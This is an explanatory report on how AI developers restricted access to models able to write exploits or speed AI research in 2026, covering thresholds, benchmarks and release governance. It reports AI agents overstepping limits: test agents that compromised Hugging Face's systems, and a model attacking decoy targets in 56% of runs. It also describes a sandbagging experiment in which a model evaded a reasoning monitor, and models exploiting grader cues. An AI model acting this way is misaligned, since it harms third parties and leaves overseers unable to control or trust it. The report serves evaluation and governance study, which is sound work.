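# Restricted access and escalation review for AI models that can write exploits or speed up AI research

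## What is restricted, and why

Restricted access means that the developer of an AI model gives the model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to people and organisations it has approved. It is usually combined with escalation review, which sends any request, account, model action or planned release that looks doubtful to a more thorough check or to people with the authority to stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the American companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all set up restricted-access programmes in 2026, mainly because their newest models could find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Such models can also do a growing share of AI research, which raises a separate concern that limits on customers do little to address.

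### How a flaw becomes an exploit and then a patch

Large programs contain mistakes. Most do little harm, but some let a person do something the system should not allow, such as reading another user's files or taking control of the machine. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, or flaw. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the software change that removes it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so called because engineers have had zero days to prepare a fix (Fortune, 2026).

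OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case in Google's Chrome browser that went through all the stages. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of Chrome that runs the small programs inside web pages. The model found that V8 skipped a safety check when converting certain values to whole numbers, so a meaningless value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly assume the position was inside the list, and a malicious page could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else. This flaw alone left an attacker inside a walled-off region of memory, but the model found a second flaw that provided a way out. The researchers confirmed both findings and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the vulnerability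 and listed it in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-15903.

A patch protects only the users who install it, so researchers normally withhold the details of a vulnerability for a time. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's programme for defenders, describes the industry convention of disclosing a vulnerability 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

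The same update shows how far repair can lag behind discovery. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then open only to approved organisations. The scans found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and found 1,587 to be real. By 22 May the company estimated it had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and 75 of these had patches. The patch count is somewhat too low, since the 90 days had mostly not run out and some maintainers patch without announcing it. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of people, and some asked it to slow down. Until a patch exists and users have installed it, anyone else who finds the same flaw can exploit it.

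### Why defence and attack need the same work

Defenders and attackers do much the same work until the defender reports a flaw and the attacker uses it to break into someone else's computer. Both read code for mistakes, guess what might go wrong, and test the guess. Both also have reason to build an exploit, the attacker to get in and the defender to learn whether the flaw is real and how much damage it allows. A defender cannot simply rely on the model's assessment, because Anthropic's figures show that of the 1,752 flaws people checked, 165 were false alarms and another 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated. Researchers may also try to break into a live server to see what an attacker could do with a flaw, as Shao (2026) notes in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

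This is called dual-use, and it makes the wording of a request a poor guide to its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from a thief who has obtained somebody else's code. A developer that judges by the wording alone has to either help both or refuse both. Developers therefore look outside the conversation for information about who the user is and whether that user owns the system or has permission to test it.

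Restricted-access programmes mostly concern requests that either a security tester or a criminal could send. Stealing passwords or deploying malware on other people's machines has no ordinary defensive use, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests whoever makes them. Reviewing code and patching known problems, by contrast, need no special permission under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, through which security professionals apply for fewer blocks.

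### The range of release choices

The most open way to release a model is to publish its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back. In a general release, the model stays on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner, and ordinary customers send requests to it. The developer can then monitor use, close accounts and change the rules.

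A developer can also release a model generally and block some of its abilities. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, or add system-level safeguards, which are separate from the model and can stop an exchange. Classifiers, for instance, are programs that sort requests and answers into allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Every customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a suitable purpose in those fields must apply for Mythos.

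Some models are released even more narrowly, to approved users only. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Google's Fairwind Program is similar. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, so that they can strengthen their systems before attackers get comparable tools.

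The last choice is to keep a model inside the company, where every model begins. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, writes that the public first heard of Mythos in March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing it and a draft blog post became public by accident. Anthropic's staff were using it before any outside organisation was announced as a user.

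These choices can change quickly. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos Preview. By November it was offering Fable 5.2 to everyone. OpenAI combined two of the choices in a single launch in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra broadly but kept its most advanced security abilities for a small group of testers.

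Staged release predates the restricted-access programmes of 2026. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in steps over nine months, smallest version first, because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. By the end, anyone could download the full model for free. The 2026 programmes instead sort users by identity and purpose, and they respond to abilities that developers have measured. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports one such measurement, on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% that November. Test exercises are easier than real targets, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating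 system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is a malicious user. Nolan cites a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools) to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. The AI handled most of the tactical work. In May 2026 Google reported that it had disrupted a planned operation built on a zero-day flaw that let attackers bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. According to Fortune, Google found evidence that the hackers had discovered the flaw with a large language model, but it did not reveal which one. The case therefore confirms the danger, but without knowing which model was used, we can't tell whether tighter access would have prevented it.

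A model can also do harm that no user asked for by stepping outside the limits its operator set, perhaps because that is the easiest way to finish its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats such unauthorised actions as a second route to severe damage, separate from misuse, and refers to a real case. Agents running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards built decoy targets into a simulation of the hardest test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general model that summer, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards that customers' sessions have, so the 56% measures the model's inclination without them and is weak evidence of how often unauthorised actions happen in ordinary use.

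The third danger is a model that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities, calls this AI self-improvement and lists it separately from cybersecurity. Even if nobody uses the models for an attack, each generation could help produce the next one sooner, leaving less time to test new abilities and build safeguards for them. Security work already lags behind AI progress, and faster AI research would widen the gap. Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's software might take years, while it expected AI abilities to advance substantially within months.

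### What limits on customers can and cannot do

Limits on customers are best suited to stopping malicious users. A criminal who cannot pass an identity check, or who loses an account after suspicious activity, has to find another tool. Other tools exist, and no developer can restrict a rival's model. In February, OpenAI expected that many capable models would soon be widely available from different providers, some with open weights. Criminals may also take over an approved account, which is presumably why OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts in its Daybreak programme on 1 September. The limits therefore make misuse harder and delay it, though people disagree about how much.

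Access restrictions do less to prevent unauthorised actions by the models themselves. The Hugging Face incident began in a test, with no malicious customer involved. An honest, vetted customer can also start an agent that takes actions the customer did not authorise. Approved customers often receive versions with fewer safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledges carry added risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Admitting few users reduces the number of occasions on which something can go wrong, but developers depend on training, isolation and monitoring to make each occasion safer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the November announcement of the company's newest security model, stresses that the model learned to stay within the scope that researchers set.

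Limits on customers do not cover the developer's own use of a model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of the systems involved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, lists further internal measures: encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring everything it does, and requiring it to pass an alignment test before staff may use it.

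For AI research the mismatch is greater, because the organisation best placed to speed up its research with a new model is the one that built it. A laboratory that withholds the model from everyone else can still use it fully, and has the computers and staff to exploit the results. Withholding the model may slow rival laboratories. Slowing the developer would require a limit on internal deployment, which a customer programme does not contain.

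### The programmes of 2026

Nearly all the restrictions that developers have announced are about cybersecurity, and they came within ten months.

| Date in 2026 | Programme or model | What opened, and to whom | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber | A pilot giving trusted users stronger security abilities, launched with GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing | Claude Mythos Preview, for launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
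| 10 August | Daybreak Blue and Red | General models with fewer safeguards (Blue) and specialised security models (Red), for approved defenders | OpenAI |
| 2 September | Fairwind Program | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners | Flynn, for Google |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | General release, with the most advanced security abilities held back for testers | OpenAI |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A specialised model, at first for selected Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI |

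The programmes have kept changing since their launch. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest of three new access tiers. Shao reports that by November Google had begun to offer vetted defenders its larger Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### From test to monitoring

Astra's release shows how testing, release decisions, and limits on users and tasks connect. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that internal evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out abilities at the Critical level, the higher of the framework's two capability thresholds. After further tests, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and launch, strengthened its protections, and then judged the remaining risk low enough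 to go ahead. At first, only a small group of testers could use the advanced security abilities. Approved members of Daybreak Blue later gained access too. Both groups could use these abilities only for defensive work that they had authority to do.

For everyone else, the safeguards were refusals trained into the model and classifiers around it. While Astra works, further classifiers check its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can halt a task partway through. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. If software is connected directly to the model, the task stops.

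## Tests that show a model needs restricted access

Before a developer can restrict a dangerous ability, it has to decide how much is too much and test whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI and Google set the limit in advance as a capability threshold at which they require stronger safeguards. Anthropic does this for some other dangers but decides about cybersecurity case by case. All three companies depend on tests that are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't.

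### The thresholds as written

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it removes obstacles that stop attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. The label soon covered more than exceptional models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of OpenAI's Instant models to receive it.

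A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human intervention, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in what OpenAI calls "many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system has extra defences that make a flaw difficult to exploit even after someone has found it. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

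Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels and has only one for cyber attacks. A model reaches this level if it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. A demonstration can in principle settle whether a model meets OpenAI's conditions, because they describe what the model can do. Google's threshold is defined by the harm that would follow, which also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves. Google therefore works out attack scenarios first and designs its tests around them.

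Anthropic has no equivalent threshold for cyber attacks. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the production of known chemical and biological weapons, the development of new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. That version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company does test for cyber ability, but the system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists those tests separately from the ones the policy requires. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of that card, Anthropic restricted the model because of its cyber ability, and the policy did not require the restriction.

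*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's general models block most security tasks because cyber work is dual-use. It does not mention any level of ability that a model has to reach before these restrictions apply. Anthropic applied the same judgement in late November, when it delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

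A written threshold helps outsiders hold a developer to its commitments, although somebody still has to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts as hardened. Anthropic's approach, which sets no cyber threshold in its scaling policy, lets it respond to an ability that nobody described beforehand, as it did with Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic released a model it should have restricted, critics could not point to a cyber threshold in that policy that it had ignored.

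### ExploitBench and its replacement

The public case for placing GPT-6 Astra at Critical begins with ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 component that were already known and patched. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model has to turn each flaw into an exploit. It receives the faulty source code, a short description of the mistake and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack.

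An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. If it runs code of its choice in any attempt, it scores 100% for that flaw. Otherwise its score is the share of the 16 signs it produced across the five attempts. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

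OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. Because the flaws are historical, Astra's training data may have included them or discussions of how to exploit them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to take control of the program. A model that can recall old exploits is useful to an attacker, but recall is weaker evidence that the model could exploit a flaw nobody has seen.

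OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks, although the tasks covered only known flaws. These two discoveries are better evidence for Critical than the perfect score, because the model could not have learned them from a published report.

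ExploitGym, a larger test, guards against the kind of substitution that Astra made. Its 869 challenges come from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). A challenge counts as solved only if the exploit retrieves a hidden piece of text from the target and a second AI model confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw. Partial progress earns no credit. Astra again did better than Sol, and used less text.

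The system card gives exact figures for four other tests. OpenAI ran SRE-Bench and Sandbox Bench itself. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function without seeing their source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software modelled on components of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
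| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, solving each at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the first two results, because SRE-Bench is built on 19 privately developed programs and all but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days.

### The browser and the operating system

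Benchmarks break an attack into pieces and supply some of them. To find out whether Astra could carry out a whole attack, OpenAI had it target a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel in a laboratory. In ordinary security research with AI, a person suggests where to look and stops the model from following dead ends. In this test, OpenAI's experts could do neither, but they supervised for safety and checked the results. Astra had an initial goal, the source code, working copies of the software, common research tools and web access, and it could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

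Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in the browser and combine them into an attack. When the browser opened a web file, the attack escaped the browser's walled-off region and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the copy Astra had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the operating system and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

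These two assessments come closest to the first condition for Critical, and OpenAI's conclusion that Astra can exploit "many well-protected systems" follows that condition's wording. The published evidence for "many" is limited to two hardened targets that Astra defeated and its results on less protected ones.

Irregular's findings are also less clear-cut than the totals in the table. Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, one of which let a user read and change any data in a widely used system without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of experts may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's long runs with dozens of assistants may have revealed more of the model's abilities. Readers who think "many" requires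 more than two successes could reasonably call Astra a borderline case, but it would be hard to argue that it was far from the threshold.

### Why the tests run with safeguards reduced

OpenAI measured the ExploitBench results with the access that approved defenders get through Daybreak Blue, so ordinary customers would not see the same performance. This is the right choice for a capability test, which should measure what the model could do on its own initiative or for somebody who got past the safeguards by jailbreaking the model, stealing it or taking over an approved account. If the safeguards stayed on, refusals would lower the score, and the developer might mistake them for a lack of skill and conclude that the model did not need safeguards.

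In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. Astra had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%.

Developers need separate tests to find out how much help an ordinary customer can get, because these figures say nothing about it.

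### Mythos Preview and the British tests

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of what the model had found in real software, including the thousands of zero-days the company announced in April. The usual benchmarks were of little help by then. The model solved every task in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and scored 0.83 out of 1 on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws. According to *Section 3* of the same third-party summary, the model also found zero-days in open-source and closed-source software and wrote working exploits for them, all with little human steering.

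The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a particular skill in isolation, whereas an attack on a company may need dozens of steps across many machines.

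For that reason AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One, The Last Ones, represents a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network that comes before the machinery, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

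AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access. The test ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. This result falls well short of OpenAI's second condition for Critical, which requires attacks on hardened targets. But restricting access may be sensible before a model reaches that level, since many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

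These results were soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Customers would have seen the same product name on both versions.

### Google's assessment of Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the cyberattacks Google is worried about, assesses the model against the cyber level, explains how Google tried to draw out the model's full ability, and includes independent external testing. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google's launch example was a critical vulnerability Argon found in software used by hospitals worldwide.

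Argon found the hospital flaw in real software, so it is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. To decide whether Argon meets its threshold, Google would also need to know whether the model can exploit such flaws, how often it succeeds, and how much more harm an attacker could do with it than without it.

### What the tests miss

A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, because a full score doesn't show how far a model exceeds what the test requires. For Astra, OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag challenges and another test it had used to assess High because the scores no longer distinguished between models. ExploitBench reached the same point when Astra scored perfectly, and SRE-Bench almost did in the first system card to include it. AISI expects ranges without defences to have the same problem and plans to add monitoring and live responses to attacks.

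Testers may also put in too little effort to find everything a model can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for each attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with a higher one. A determined attacker can use more tokens and try out different instructions and tools for months. Google warns in its framework that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them, so it calls for cautious tests. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers.

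Putting more effort into a test does not help if the model recognises it and does badly on purpose. To check whether it would notice this, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

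Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and OpenAI does not report that it held back in the cyber tests. If it did, the finding that Astra is Critical would be even stronger. The weakness matters more for a future model that scores just below a threshold, because its developer could mistake a deliberate failure for a lack of ability.

Errors such as contamination and faulty grading can make models look more capable than they are. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can discover flaws in browser engines, OpenAI found that the public grader did not reliably detect whether a model had triggered the flaw in question, so it added a second AI agent to trace the cause of each crash. In a biology test, a label in the test's software contained the words "single_true". Some unfinished versions of a model inferred from it that only one of five candidates was correct, and OpenAI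 retired the test.

Benchmarks also differ greatly from a real company's defended network, where an intruder has to avoid being noticed and defenders can cut off access partway through the attack. In Irregular's short single-skill challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and 100% in simulated network attacks, but 52% in evasion. A model can therefore be excellent at writing exploits but unreliable at using them undetected. This is somewhat reassuring for organisations that watch their networks closely, but less so for browser and phone makers, because attackers can reach their users without first entering a guarded network.

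### Acting before there is proof

Tests are more likely to miss an ability than to show one the model lacks, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A working exploit against a new target proves that the model can produce one. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

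The main argument for acting when a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold is that confirming it takes time. In Astra's case, about three and a half weeks passed between that finding in August and the conclusion that the model was Critical. In the meantime, OpenAI tightened the model's isolation and monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter rules. If it had waited for proof, its staff would have continued training and using a Critical model under weaker controls. The expert assessments also required Astra to attack real software, which is another reason to have the controls in place before the proof exists.

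Rapid progress is another reason to act early. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. At this pace, a test that takes a few months to prepare may be out of date by the time it is ready.

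Hardly any ability can be ruled out completely, so a "cannot rule out" rule, taken literally, would restrict models that pose little danger and deprive defenders of tools they could have used. Somebody has to judge how close to the threshold a model must come before the doubt is serious enough to justify restricting access.

Google builds that judgement into its procedure with alert thresholds, set low enough to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. A model that reaches one gets a closer assessment and usually stronger safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. If Google decides that a model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the framework also lets it move the alert threshold. This avoids needless restrictions, but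 it means Google can change its own threshold after a model has reached it.

Anthropic has had the same problem with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and that this required more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

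## How a release decision is reviewed

Once tests suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, people inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide whether their company can keep training it, use it internally or release it. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and in some cases Anthropic needs approval from both its board and a separate trust.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, does the first review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group works from two reports. One of them, the Capabilities Report, contains the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. After studying it, the group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation.

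The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stricter conditions. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

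Safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For Astra, OpenAI considered three cyber catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the international financial system. OpenAI's safeguards also target lesser crimes, but a model can pass this test and still help someone break into a small company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has a much lower threshold and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

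At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI says the advisory group has no power to "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI made the committee independent, its *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, director of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Executives brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, but the framework does not require the board's consent for a release, so the directors have to step in if they disagree.

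Employees have a smaller role. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report, in which the company assesses the risks from its models and explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. Sometimes it argues partly that a model adds little to the risk other developers already create. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a report that relies on this argument needs the approval of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. This adds a check on the argument a company is most tempted to use, since it can nearly always point to a less careful rival.

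Outside review is required only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". GovAI describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the veto points for senior executives, the board and the Trust are among the commitments that matter most. But he points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, but the April revision strengthened outside oversight.

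Google also keeps the decision inside the company. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body accepted its safety case, a written argument that the risks were under control. Google assigned internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, to review its plans.

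### Astra from August to September

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. It had not established that the model was Critical, but it says it treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out. The table follows OpenAI's announcements, except for the order of access on 3 September, which comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

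| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI held back | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work that met them |
| 18 August | OpenAI described slower training and a coming revision of its framework | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, and many Astra and cyber workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
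| 28 August | OpenAI restarted a large training run | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient | The most advanced security abilities, for all but a group of testers | Preparation for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra | The same abilities | Access for approved organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days" |

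On 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, on the latest models it intended to release. It later explained that this pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The finding of 7 August then led to stricter requirements for work with Astra, and only the work that failed to meet them had to stop. Some press coverage suggested a complete stop. A caption in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said that OpenAI "halts frontier training", and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* referred to "this pause in its development".

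Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* kept closer to this account, distinguishing the two-week pause from the large run that was still on hold. The slowdown was partial, but OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so other research had to wait longer.

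It is harder to say whether this was enough under OpenAI's own rules. For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, and it announced its assessments of Astra on 1 and 3 September without presenting one. It had restarted the large run, meant for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

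OpenAI could reply that it met the rule by specifying the necessary controls in August and stopping the work that fell short of them. That reading is reasonable, but it means OpenAI wrote the standard while building the safeguards that had to meet it. The 2025 framework describes security controls for High models over two pages and gives none for Critical ones. An outsider can therefore compare Astra's safeguards with what OpenAI promised in August, but not with a standard that existed before the company had a model to release.

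### Mythos Preview and Argon

To release Astra to paying customers, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards would prevent misuse by people it had not vetted. Anthropic avoided that question in April by releasing Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

In May Anthropic still considered no company's safeguards strong enough, but in June it eased the restriction by releasing a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The safeguards may well have improved enough in the meantime, but the scaling policy had not required the restriction and so contained no test for lifting it.

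On 30 September, Google opened Argon to users outside the company, but at first only to members of its Fairwind Program. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, counts more than 650 organisations in the program, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing abilities at this level "requires a phased approach", and Google said it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

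Google's approach lets defenders start work before the public safeguards are ready, while Google watches how they use the model. Google must also trust hundreds of organisations, because Fairwind members received a version without cyber guardrails. Giving the model to defenders first limited only outside access. Google's internal teams had the same version, and thousands of its employees were already using Argon.

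OpenAI gave approved organisations a much shorter head start with Astra as a whole, and a few days is too little time to find and repair many flaws. The longer restriction on Astra's most advanced security abilities matters more, if the safeguards on the general version prevent people from using those abilities.

### The company as judge of its own safeguards

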